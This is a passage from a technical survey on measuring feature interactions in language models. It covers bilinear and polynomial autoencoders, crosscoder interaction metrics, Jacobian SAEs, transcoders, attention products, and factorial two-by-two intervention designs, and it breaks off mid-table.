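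Dooms and Gauderis call the comparison with a TopK SAE unfair because the SAE reconstructs $x$ rather than the products. They estimate that a small relative error on $x$ roughly doubles on the products. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders often had lower error than the SAE. But the SAE had 50 active latents, while a bilinear autoencoder has no cutoff that sets weak latents to zero. When they added a TopK step to one bilinear autoencoder, it needed more than 500 active latents to reconstruct as well as the other bilinear autoencoders.

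A later paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), compared three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. In the most restricted version, each latent was a single product. In the second, a latent could combine a few products, and in the third, any number. The error fell with each step, as expected, because each version includes the previous one as a special case.

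Dooms and colleagues found that autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty shared just 15–50% of their individual latents, although their overall reconstructions were more than 90% similar at comparable sparsity. A researcher who interprets a single quadratic latent may therefore be describing an arbitrary division of the space. Their paper leaves causal ablation of these latents to future work.

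### Where the designs agree

| Design | What it multiplies | What it reconstructs | Reconstruction error compared with an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolySAE | Latents, in the decoder | The activation vector | Equal or higher in 9 of 12 comparisons |
| Factorization machine, sequential | Latents, in a separate module | The SAE's error | 23.4% lower, almost entirely through the linear part |
| Factorization machine, joint | Latents, in a separate module | The activation vector, together with the SAE | 41.3% lower, against a baseline with fewer parameters |
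| Bilinear autoencoder | Weighted sums of the activation vector, in the encoder | Products of the vector's entries | Often lower after a correction, but with many more active latents |

Results from all three designs suggest that linear terms account for most of what a dictionary can reconstruct. The PolySAE comparison is the best controlled, because its SAE baselines had the same number of latents, the same sparsity and nearly the same number of parameters. Adding products did not generally improve reconstruction in that comparison.

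The results are less consistent across designs on how complex the nonlinear structure is. For GPT-2 small, Koromilas and colleagues found that using more than 64 entries of $v$ for the products didn't reduce the error. In Dooms and colleagues' bilinear autoencoders, five dimensions captured most latents well when each latent could combine only a few products, but without that limit the latents spread over many dimensions. The low-dimensional structure may therefore come partly from the constraints researchers impose.

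Product terms may still be a convenient description even if a linear dictionary reconstructs equally well, and PolySAE's better single latents are a practical benefit whatever their cause. But neither reconstruction error nor a probe can show that the language model uses a learned product. Testing this requires changing the product term while holding the first-order terms fixed, then measuring the model's output. Koromilas and colleagues steered only with first-order directions, and Dooms and colleagues have not yet intervened. The closest attempt is Claflin's clamping of a nonlinear unit.

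## Interactions in the step from one layer to the next

A dictionary trained on one layer's activations describes what the model has computed so far, but not what the next layer does with it. Two features can add in the residual stream and still interact in the next MLP, as in the earlier AND example. Several methods therefore describe the step between layers, either by approximating what an MLP or attention layer does with each latent or by deriving the interactions from the layer's weights.

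### Splitting a neuron's output

Suppose a dictionary describes an activation vector as $x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \epsilon$. A neuron in the next MLP takes the dot product of $x$ with its input weights $w$ and adds its own bias $c$. If we leave out normalization, its input is

$$t = \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (b + \epsilon) + c.$$

Each latent contributes $z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, and these contributions add. But the neuron's output is $\sigma(t)$, and a nonlinear function of a sum generally can't be written as a sum of separate functions of each term.

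Suppose latent A contributes 3 to a neuron's input, latent B contributes −2 and everything else is zero. After a ReLU the output is 1. It would be 3 with A alone and 0 with B alone, so the interaction contrast is 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2. If we add A first and then B, A gets credit for 3 and B for −2. In the opposite order, B gets 0 and A gets 1. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values from game theory, 2 for A and −1 for B. All three splits add up to the correct output, and nothing in the neuron's computation makes one of them the right one. The ambiguity disappears only when the ReLU acts linearly, as it would if B contributed 2 instead of −2.

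Methods that trace circuits of latents often avoid this problem by using gradients. Marks and colleagues estimate a latent's effect by multiplying its change by the gradient of the readout, or by an average of gradients at ten points along the change. They found that even the single-gradient estimate was accurate outside the earliest parts of the model. But adding accurate estimates for single latents can give the wrong joint effect. If the readout is the product $ab$ and both latents are at 1, the gradient correctly predicts that removing either one lowers the readout by 1. Adding the two estimates predicts that removing both lowers it by 2, but the actual drop is 1.

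### A bound on a layer's error

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of interaction from the question of how much of a model a crosscoder explains. The researchers use a standard called a compact proof, which is based on the idea that someone who understands a model should be able to prove that its loss is low with less computation than running the model on every input. A crosscoder is a natural starting point because a single list of latent activations, $u$, describes every layer.

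Let $a^l$ be the true activation at layer $l$, $\hat a^l$ the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, and $f^l$ the function that the layer computes, so that $a^l = f^l(a^{l-1})$. The triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert a^l - \hat a^l \rVert \le K^l\, \lVert a^{l-1} - \hat a^{l-1} \rVert + \lVert f^l(\hat a^{l-1}) - \hat a^l \rVert,$$

where $K^l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The first term is error inherited from the layer below. The second is the difference between running the reconstruction through the real layer and reading the next layer's activation off the crosscoder.

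To bound the second term, the researchers approximate the layer by a sum of functions $g_v(u_v)$, one for each latent $v$:

$$\lVert f^l(\hat a^{l-1}) - \hat a^l \rVert \le \Big\lVert f^l(\hat a^{l-1}) - \sum_v g_v(u_v) \Big\rVert + \Big\lVert \sum_v g_v(u_v) - \hat a^l \Big\rVert.$$

The first term on the right measures how far the layer is from treating the latents separately, and they take it as the error due to interaction.

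For an MLP, they use a very simple approximation. At each neuron and each token, the dominant latent is the one whose contribution to the neuron's input is largest in absolute value. They calculate the neuron's output as if it received only that contribution and its bias. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the resulting error is at most the total size of the contributions left out. From this they define the interaction metric between the dominant latent $i$ and another latent $j$ at neuron $k$:

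$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert w_k^{\text{out}} \rVert}{N}\,\big|\,u_j\,(w_k^{\text{in}} \cdot d_j)\,\big|.$$

Here $w_k^{\text{in}}$ and $w_k^{\text{out}}$ are the neuron's input and output weights, $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $N$ is a scale factor based on the size of the residual stream.

### What the metric measures

For example, a neuron might have two active latents and a bias of zero. Latent A has an activation of 2 and its direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the input weights, so it contributes 3. Latent B has an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.25, so it contributes 1. If the output weights have length 2 and $N$ is 4, the metric is (2/4) × 1 = 0.5. The table shows what happens when the signs of the contributions change.

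| A's contribution | B's contribution | Neuron's output | Output from A alone | Interaction contrast | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The metric is the same in every row because it uses only the size of B's contribution. In the first row the latents add, so the contrast is zero. In the third row the single-latent approximation is exact, but the latents interact, because A prevents B from having the effect it would have alone. The metric also ignores the neuron's bias. With a bias of −3, the contrast in the first row would be 1 instead of 0.

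A small metric still guarantees a weak interaction at that neuron. Adding B changes the ReLU's output by an amount between zero and B's contribution, whether or not A is present, so the contrast cannot exceed B's contribution in size. A large metric shows only that two latents feed the same neuron. Even if they interact there, another neuron may cancel the interaction. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, so two neurons with opposite input and output weights can together compute a linear function.

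The published rankings fit this reading. In a crosscoder trained in the ordinary way, the seven highest-ranked pairs all contained the same latent, which responded to conflict-driven dialogue and plot twists. A latent that contributes strongly to many neurons would score highly with many partners even if it interacted with none of them. The researchers also used the metric to sort 1,536 latents into 73 clusters. Given descriptions of some of a cluster's latents, GPT-4o picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This suggests that latents that share neurons tend to have related meanings, but it doesn't show whether they interact.

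### Training for one latent per neuron

The metric is easy to differentiate, so the researchers used it as a training penalty. They added the average size of all non-dominant contributions, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the crosscoder's loss. Most of their experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, with about 20 latents active per token.

Without the penalty, the dominant latent supplied an average of 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. In the example above, A's share is 75%. Training with the penalty could raise the average share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. At $\lambda = 1000$ the share reached 80% and the loss rose by about 20%. At $\lambda = 2000$ the figures were 92% and 25%. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

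To test whether the dominant latent was enough for the model's predictions, they removed every other contribution at each neuron of the second layer. With $\lambda = 200$, this preserved 63% of the cross-entropy that the same crosscoder recovered with all its latents, compared with 10% for a crosscoder trained without the penalty. Each neuron keeps its own dominant latent and can switch to another at the next token, so the 63% doesn't mean that one latent explains most of the layer. Which latent a neuron keeps also depends on the whole combination of active latents, because they must all be compared to find the dominant one.

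The stronger penalties also do more harm than the rise in reconstruction loss suggests. At $\lambda = 1000$, the crosscoder recovered only about half as much of the model's performance in the second layer as the unpenalized crosscoder.

The researchers compared their results with the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, an established way to assign a function's output to single inputs and pairs. For a neuron with $m$ active latents and output $G(T)$ when only the latents in set $T$ contribute, the index for a pair is

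$$\mathcal{I}_{ij} = \frac{2}{m} \sum_{T} \frac{G(T \cup \{i,j\}) - G(T \cup \{i\}) - G(T \cup \{j\}) + G(T)}{\binom{m-1}{|T|}},$$

where $T$ ranges over all sets of the other latents. The numerator is the interaction contrast, so the index is a weighted average of contrasts over all backgrounds. With only two latents it equals the contrast, and it would be zero in the first row of the table above.

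Calculating the index exactly takes time exponential in the number of latents, so they estimated it by sampling. Ablations based on the index gave qualitatively similar results to those based on the metric. The penalty also moved much of the neurons' output from the pair terms to the single terms. This is better evidence than the metric alone, because it shows the penalty reduced actual contrasts between latents. It doesn't show that the metric ranks individual pairs correctly, since the comparison covered only ablations and totals.

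The researchers have not yet produced the compact proof. They obtain useful bounds for single MLP layers, but state that their bounds for the whole model would be vacuous, meaning too loose to establish anything about its performance. Such bounds become loose partly because the stretching factors multiply, so if each of four layers can triple an error, the initial error can grow 81-fold. The researchers have also not derived bounds for layer normalization or completed those for attention.

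### Sparse computation or a sparse description

The penalty changes the crosscoder but not the language model. A lower score could mean that the new latents are closer to the units the model computes with, or that an interaction is now hidden inside them.

The AND neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, shows how the second case could arise. Suppose the model stores $a$ and $b$ along orthogonal directions $u$ and $v$, and two dictionaries are applied to a text with both features. The first has latents for $a$ and $b$, which contribute 1 each, so the dominant share is 50% and the contrast is 1. The second has latents for "$a$ only", "$b$ only" and "both", with directions $u$, $v$ and $u + v$. At most one of these is active on any text, so the dominant share is 100% and no latents ever interact. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the neuron is the same for both. With the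 second dictionary, the encoder computes the AND when it selects which of the three latents to activate.

This strategy needs many latents if features occur in many combinations, so a small crosscoder can make only limited use of it. Automated interpretability scores were almost the same with and without the penalty, but a latent for a combination can be as easy to describe as a latent for a single feature.

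The researchers ran a useful control on a small transformer trained to do modular addition (adding numbers and taking the remainder). Its neurons are known to combine sine and cosine components, and the network needs both. The reconstruction broke down when the penalty pushed the dominant share above 60%, so the penalty can't make every network look sparse with little damage to the reconstruction. But the share did reach 60% before the breakdown, even though these neurons combine components. Reaching 60% in TinyStories with almost no damage to the reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the neurons there use features separately.

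Training the same crosscoders on a model with random weights would help show how much of the concentration comes from the penalty alone. It would also help to switch two latents on and off in the original MLP and measure the contrast in its output directly.

### Maps from latents to latents

Another approach is to place one dictionary before an MLP and another after it, then examine how the output latents depend on the input latents. In an early informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a researcher fitted linear and nonlinear maps between the two sets of latents. The nonlinear maps fitted better on average, but for most output latents the difference was tiny. By an admittedly arbitrary threshold, a linear map was good enough for 78% of output latents in one layer and 96–99% in four others.

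One fitted latent was approximately 0.68 times a latent for words like "said", minus 0.21 times a latent for "said" after a quotation. The researcher interpreted this as "said, but not after a quotation", a logical combination of two features. But the second latent is active only when the first is, so the fit cannot show whether the two latents add or interact.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the two dictionaries together so that each output latent would depend on few input latents. They penalized the sum of the absolute values of the slopes $\partial y_i / \partial z_j$, which measure how much output latent $i$ changes per small change in input latent $j$. The Jacobian is the table of these slopes. With 32 active latents on each side, only 1,024 slopes per token can be nonzero, which makes the calculation feasible.

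The penalty made the Jacobian much sparser with only a slight loss in reconstruction. In Farnik and colleagues' random-weights control, Jacobians were sparser in trained models than in randomized ones, and the penalty helped more in the trained models. This is evidence that their method finds structure the model has learned.

They then tested whether the slopes also predict large changes. They varied one input latent while holding the others fixed, and recorded one output latent. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it, and 2% had another shape. They conclude that the MLP is approximately linear when described in these latents.

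This result doesn't show that the latents add. The product $z_1 z_2$ is a straight line in $z_1$ for any fixed $z_2$, and a straight line in $z_2$ for any fixed $z_1$, so it would pass the test perfectly. What matters is whether the slope for one latent changes when another latent changes. For active latents, the Jacobian is

$$J = W_y^{\text{enc}}\, W_2\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(t)\big)\, W_1\, W_x^{\text{dec}},$$

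where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weights. Only the neurons' slopes, $\sigma'(t)$, vary with the text. If they were constant, the latents would add, and an interaction appears when one latent changes the slopes that apply to another. Farnik and colleagues measured how the slope for a latent changes with that same latent, which leaves this question open. Their method can still narrow the search. An output latent that depends on 3 inputs instead of 32 has 3 pairs to test instead of 496.

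### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces an MLP's neurons with sparse latents. Each latent takes a weighted sum of the MLP's input, applies a threshold and writes its direction to the output. Contributions from earlier latents add up in the weighted sum, and any interaction between them happens at the threshold. For example, the AND neuron could be a single transcoder latent.

Researchers use this property to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another on a given prompt. They freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from that prompt, so each latent's input is an exact sum of earlier contributions. The graph describes the unmodified prompt, and its linear account no longer holds if an intervention moves a latent across its threshold.

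*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) objects that transcoders bypass the MLP, since they learn a substitute for it from data. A transcoder may match the MLP on ordinary text but combine features differently on unusual text. An interaction found in the transcoder's weights is therefore a hypothesis about the original MLP.

### Bilinear MLPs

One kind of MLP allows exact calculation of interactions. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$, with no other nonlinearity. If $x$ is a sum of latents $z_i d_i$, the layer's output along any chosen direction is

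$$y = \sum_i q_{ii} z_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} q_{ij} z_i z_j,$$

and the coefficients $q_{ij}$ follow from the weights and the latents' directions.

Suppose a neuron multiplies two sums. Latent A contributes 1 to the first sum and 3 to the second, and latent B contributes 2 to the first and 1 to the second. The output is 3 × 4 = 12 with both present, 3 with A alone, 2 with B alone, and 0 with neither. The contrast is 12 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 7, which equals the cross terms, 1 × 1 + 2 × 3. Adding other latents doesn't change this number, whereas in a ReLU neuron the contrast depends on the other active latents.

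Pearce and colleagues applied the method to a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs, trained on children's stories. In an example they describe as cherry-picked, an output latent responds to words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its strongest coefficients link negation latents with latents that promote negative words. Neither type has much effect alone, so the circuit resembles an AND gate.

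They also rewrote the coefficients for each output latent as a sum of squares, $\sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$, where the $v_i$ are orthogonal directions called eigenvectors. This form has no cross terms. For example, the product $ab$ becomes $\frac14 (a+b)^2 - \frac14 (a-b)^2$. So whether a layer contains interactions between features depends on which directions we count as features.

For most output latents, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate the activation with a correlation above 0.75. But the result was sensitive to the dictionary. Training an SAE 16 times as long raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although it lowered the SAE's reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15.

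Most current language models use a related layer called SwiGLU, which passes one of the two sums through a nonlinear function before multiplying, so the exact formula no longer holds. In small models trained on equal amounts of data, replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer raised the loss only slightly, from 1.321 to 1.337. With equal training time, the two losses were nearly identical. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during fine-tuning. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned without the change.

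For an existing model, the method gives exact results only about a converted copy. The copy has different weights and may combine features differently from the original, even if its loss is similar. The results are also exact for only one layer at a time, because two bilinear layers in a row produce products of up to four latents.

### Products in attention

Ordinary transformers do contain an exact product of features, in attention. To decide how much position $i$ should attend to position $j$, an attention head computes a query vector from the first position and a key vector from the second, and takes their dot product. If latents describe both positions, the part of this score that comes from them is

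$$\sum_k \sum_l z_k^{(i)} z_l^{(j)}\, c_{kl}, \qquad c_{kl} = (W_Q d_k) \cdot (W_K d_l),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights. Suppose a query latent for "a verb comes next" has strength 2, a key latent for "subject of the sentence" has strength 3, and their coefficient is 0.5. Together they add 3 to the score. If either is absent, this term is zero, so the contrast is 3.

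*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses feature interactions to explain attention patterns and adds the explanations to attribution graphs. Without these explanations, graphs that freeze attention show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* includes a similar analysis. The researchers first subtracted the average activation at each position to separate a head's default behavior from the effect of particular latents. In one example text, a single query-key pair had a much larger coefficient than any other. If this pattern is common, a short list of pairs might explain most attention scores, but the researchers present the analysis as early progress.

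The products are exact only for the scores. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, so each position's weight depends on the scores of all the others. With two positions and scores of 3 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.95. If the second also scores 3, the first position's weight drops to 0.5, although its own latents haven't changed. Raising the first score from 3 to 6 while the second stays at 0 increases the first position's weight only from 0.95 to 0.998. A pair of latents can therefore have a large coefficient and almost no effect on what the head does.

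## How to build a two-by-two intervention

A product term in a dictionary, or a coefficient calculated from a layer's weights, only predicts what happens when two features are present together. The direct test is to switch each feature on and off and record the outcome for all four combinations. Published experiments often leave out some of these combinations. For example, Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 small with their "surgery" and "transgender" directions together but reported no runs with either direction alone.

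### From subtraction to factorial designs

Psychologists and brain researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders (1818–1889) timed people on a simple reaction and on one that also required a choice, and took the difference as the time needed to choose. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) calls him the first scientist to apply subtraction to cognition. In most early brain-imaging studies, researchers similarly added a component to a task, subtracted the original task's scan from the new one and attributed the remaining activity to the added component.

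Subtraction works only if the new component leaves the old ones unchanged, an assumption called pure insertion. Friston and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that this assumption fails in the brain, and that researchers can test it by varying two components in a factorial design. In their example, retrieving an object's name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, but it strongly changed how that area responded to objects. Researchers who studied name retrieval alone would have missed the area's role in naming. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses a factorial design to compare five changes to the design and training of language models, and traces the method to a 1935 work by the statistician Ronald Fisher.

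Factorial designs matter just as much when researchers remove parts of a system. *Modules and brain mapping* (Friston and Price, 2011) describes two patients who could still read despite damage to one of two brain pathways, and a third who had damage to both and read poorly. The first two cases alone would wrongly suggest that reading needs neither pathway. Ablating one attention head at a time in a language model can mislead in the same way if two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other. If performance is 1 with both heads intact, 1 with either one removed and 0 with both removed, the interaction contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

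Measuring single components more carefully doesn't reveal how they interact. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports a test on an artificial system with a planted interaction between two components that had no first-order effects. No rescaling of the single-component estimates could reveal the interaction.

### The procedure

1. State the claim as a prediction about a contrast. It should name the model, the two factors, where to set them, the readout and its scale. For example: "In GPT-2 small, adding both directions at layer 8 raises the logit of 'reassignment' relative to 'heart' by more than the sum of their separate effects."
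2. Choose two factors and set them before measuring the outcome. Sorting natural texts by whether a latent happened to fire doesn't count, because the texts that make it fire also differ in other ways.
3. Run all four cells on the same prompts, with the same meaning of "on" and "off" throughout.
4. Compute the contrast for each prompt.
5. Average the contrasts and calculate an interval that reflects how much they vary between prompts.

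Here are invented results for five prompts, with a difference between two logits as the readout.

| Prompt | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −1.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.44 | 1.56 | 1.22 | 2.94 | 0.6 |

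The additive null predicts a joint effect of 1.12 + 0.78 = 1.90. The actual effect is 2.50, so the mean contrast is 0.60. The contrasts have a standard deviation of 0.31, which gives a standard error of 0.31/√5 = 0.14 for their mean. The 95% interval, from the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, runs from 0.22 to 0.98. If each cell had used different prompts with the same spread, the standard error would have been about 2.1, because the logit differences vary far more between prompts than the contrasts do.

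Running a model twice on the same text gives the same logits, apart from rounding, so a single contrast has no measurement noise and the interval describes only the variation between prompts. With more prompts, researchers often use a bootstrap, as in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They repeatedly resample the prompts with replacement, average the contrast over each new set, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. If the prompts come from a few templates, researchers should resample whole templates instead, since prompts that share a template are not independent.

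### Three designs

The same arithmetic can test different claims, depending on what the experimenter sets and measures.

| Claim | What to set | What to measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoding contains an interaction | Two concepts in the text | The activation vector at one layer | A contrast in the vector |
| Later layers compute an interaction | Two latents at one layer | A later layer or the output | A contrast in the readout |
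| A particular latent carries the interaction | Two concepts in the text, with the latent either free or clamped | The output | A difference between two contrasts |

### Two concepts in the text

To test the encoding, one writes each prompt in four versions and records the activation at the same layer and token position. The contrast $I$ is then a vector, so one needs a way to judge its size. If $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the main effects of the two concepts, also vectors, the interaction's share of the variance among the four average activations is

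$$\frac{\lVert I \rVert^2}{4\lVert M_a \rVert^2 + 4\lVert M_b \rVert^2 + \lVert I \rVert^2}.$$

If the main effects have lengths 4 and 3 and the contrast has length 2, the share is 4/104, or about 4%. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses this kind of share to check whether an activation is the sum of one part that depends on the task and another that depends on the current token.

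Random variation between prompts gives the average contrast some length even when there is no interaction, so a small share may be noise. A simple check is to average the contrast separately over each half of the prompts and take the dot product of the two averages. If there is no interaction, this product will be positive about as often as negative.

A contrast in the encoding doesn't show that the model uses it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as one saying that the time from January 13 to March 13 is as long as the time from May 13 to a date the model has to complete (July). They varied the three months independently and used ten wordings whose tokens lined up, so that no word changed position. They split the activation at the last token into an average, a part for each month, a part for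 each pair of months and a part for all three. With only two settings per factor, the part for a pair would be plus or minus a quarter of the contrast.

All three pairs of months had a clear structure, organized by the difference between the two months, but the answer requires only the difference between the first and second months. When Arora and colleagues subtracted the part for that pair around layers 15 to 17, the right month was among the model's top three guesses much less often than the usual 85% of the time. Subtracting the part for either of the other pairs had little effect. Their control experiments suggest that such structure can arise simply because the months appear in the same text. An interaction in the encoding can therefore be large and orderly without affecting how well the model does the task.

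### Two latents in the model

To test the computation, one leaves the text alone and edits the activation $h$. If latents $i$ and $j$ contribute $\delta_i = z_i d_i$ and $\delta_j = z_j d_j$, the contrast for ablation is

$$I = g(h) - g(h - \delta_i) - g(h - \delta_j) + g(h - \delta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $g$ runs the rest of the model and returns the readout. One should compute both contributions once, from the unedited run. Ablating the first latent and running the encoder again may change the activation of the second, and the edits would no longer add exactly.

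*Behavioral Compositionality* proves that separate effects explain the readout completely if $g$ is a weighted sum plus a constant on all the tested activations. The code can therefore be checked by replacing the rest of the model with a weighted sum, which should make the contrast zero up to rounding. Measuring the contrast after each later layer shows where it first appears.

Some researchers report how much each ablation lowers the readout instead of the readout itself. For example, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) ablates two sites in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and subtracts the two separate drops from the joint drop. This gives the same number as the contrast but with the opposite sign, so two heads that back each other up have an interaction of +1 instead of −1. The paper also illustrates why "off" must mean the same thing in every cell. In all five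 cases studied, the effects of ablating a circuit and patching it (replacing its activations with those from another prompt) differed by 0.22 to 0.85.

Removing a latent is also different from removing a concept from the text. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) described each prompt with a few attributes, such as which name it repeats. To judge an edit to one attribute, they compared its effect on the model's behavior with the effect of inserting the activation from a prompt that differed only in that attribute. Making this comparison for each cell would show whether a contrast between latents is evidence about the concepts they seem to represent.

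### Testing whether one latent carries the interaction

Suppose a change of two concepts in the text produces a contrast at the output, and a dictionary has a latent that seems to represent their combination. To test that latent, one runs the four texts twice, once normally and once with the latent clamped at a fixed value, which makes eight cells. The three-way term is the difference between the two contrasts:

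$$T = I_{\text{free}} - I_{\text{clamped}}.$$

Clamping the latent at zero could lead to either of these invented results for a logit.

| Latent | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Clamped, result A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Clamped, result B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In result A, the three-way term is 2, so clamping the latent removes the whole interaction. In result B, clamping lowers every logit by 2 but leaves the contrast unchanged, so the latent affects the output without carrying the interaction. A test of the clamp's average effect would favor result B, as would a test of whether the contrast differs from zero while the latent is clamped. Of the three measures, only the three-way term correctly identifies result A as the one where the latent carries the interaction.

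The comparison should include runs in which the latent is free. Suppose the latent's activation is $z = ab$ and the logit is $a + b + 2z$. With the latent free, the contrast is 2. With it clamped at −4, 0 or 4, its value no longer depends on the text, so the contrast is zero each time. An experimenter who compared only the clamped runs would find no three-way term and might wrongly conclude that the latent plays no part in the interaction, when it carries all of it. Comparing clamp values tests whether the latent's level changes how strongly the two concepts interact elsewhere. Claflin's experiment varied formality and emotion at several clamp values (see "The formality and emotion experiment").

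In a related test without a dictionary, Arora and colleagues subtracted the part for the first two months at layer 15, and the later part that depends on all three months did not emerge. This is stronger evidence that the first interaction feeds into the second than their order of appearance is.

### The scale of the readout

The additive null depends on the scale on which effects are measured. Suppose the probability of a token is 0.1 with neither feature and 0.3 with either one alone. If effects add in probability, the predicted probability with both is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. If they add in logits while the other tokens' logits stay fixed, they also add in the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the predicted probability is about 0.62.

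| Scale | Neither | First only | Second only | Predicted for both | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Log-probability | −2.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.11 | 0.90 |

If the measured probability is 0.55, the features reinforce each other on the probability scale but weaken each other on the other two. All of these descriptions are correct, so a claim that two features "interact" is incomplete unless the scale is specified.

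Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this point about memory experiments. In his example, recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in the other, which suggests faster forgetting in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the quality of the stored information to the probability of recall. The interaction remained under two of them, disappeared under one and reversed under the other.

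The difference between two tokens' logits is a natural choice of readout because it is linear in the final normalized vector. It equals the difference between their log-probabilities, since the softmax denominator cancels. Raising all logits equally changes neither this difference nor the predictions. Makelov and colleagues use it because it can detect effects too small to change the model's answer.

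Accuracy is a particularly risky readout because it can suggest an interaction when the effects on the logits simply add. Suppose the correct token leads by 3 logits and each of two ablations lowers its lead by 2. The lead is then 1 after either ablation and −1 after both, so the model gets the answer wrong only when both components are ablated. The same pattern would appear if the two components backed each other up. The same doubt applies to the patients who could read after damage to one pathway if the researchers recorded only whether reading was impaired.

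### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

In a crossover interaction, one feature raises the outcome when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present. No change of scale that preserves the order of outcomes can make these effects additive. If they were additive, the feature would have the same effect whether or not the other was present. Changing the scale can stretch or shrink the two effects, but they will still have opposite directions.

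| Pattern | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Can a change of scale remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.62 | Yes, log-odds does |
| Crossover | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| AND | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No, but only if the first three values are exactly equal |

The effects of one feature at the two settings of the other are $M + I/2$ and $M - I/2$, where $M$ is the feature's main effect and $I$ is the interaction contrast. These effects have opposite signs when $|I| > 2|M|$, so an interaction is a crossover only if this holds for at least one of the features. In the five-prompt example, the main effects are 1.42 and 1.08 and the contrast is 0.6, so the interaction is not a crossover and a change of scale could remove it. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three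 effects in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable, even when it is a main effect.

Patterns like AND are a borderline case. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues classify them separately in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011) because they depend on an effect being exactly zero, which a nonsignificant test cannot establish. A neuron's output after a ReLU can be exactly zero in three of the four cells. But almost any edit changes a logit slightly, so an AND computed inside the model may look like a removable interaction at the output.

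Crossover interactions are rare in practice, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from one year of a journal on aging and found only four that would remain under any change of scale. They also showed 100 students and researchers a removable interaction, and only four recognized that a change of scale could remove it.

Log-probability rises with log-odds at a decreasing rate, so if both features raise a token's log-probability and the contrast on that scale is positive, the contrast in log-odds must be positive too. A negative contrast in log-probability doesn't determine the sign of the contrast in log-odds. In the example with a measured probability of 0.55, a measurement of 0.62 would still have given a negative contrast in log-probability, but a contrast of zero in log-odds.

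### Why size matters more than significance

Choosing the logit scale removes the effect of softmax but not of the model's other nonlinear steps. Normalization alone can produce a nonzero contrast. Suppose the activation is $(3, 0, 0)$, and two linearly stored features add $(0, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 4)$. The model divides the vector by its length, and one logit is the sum of the last two entries.

| Features present | Activation | Length | Logit |
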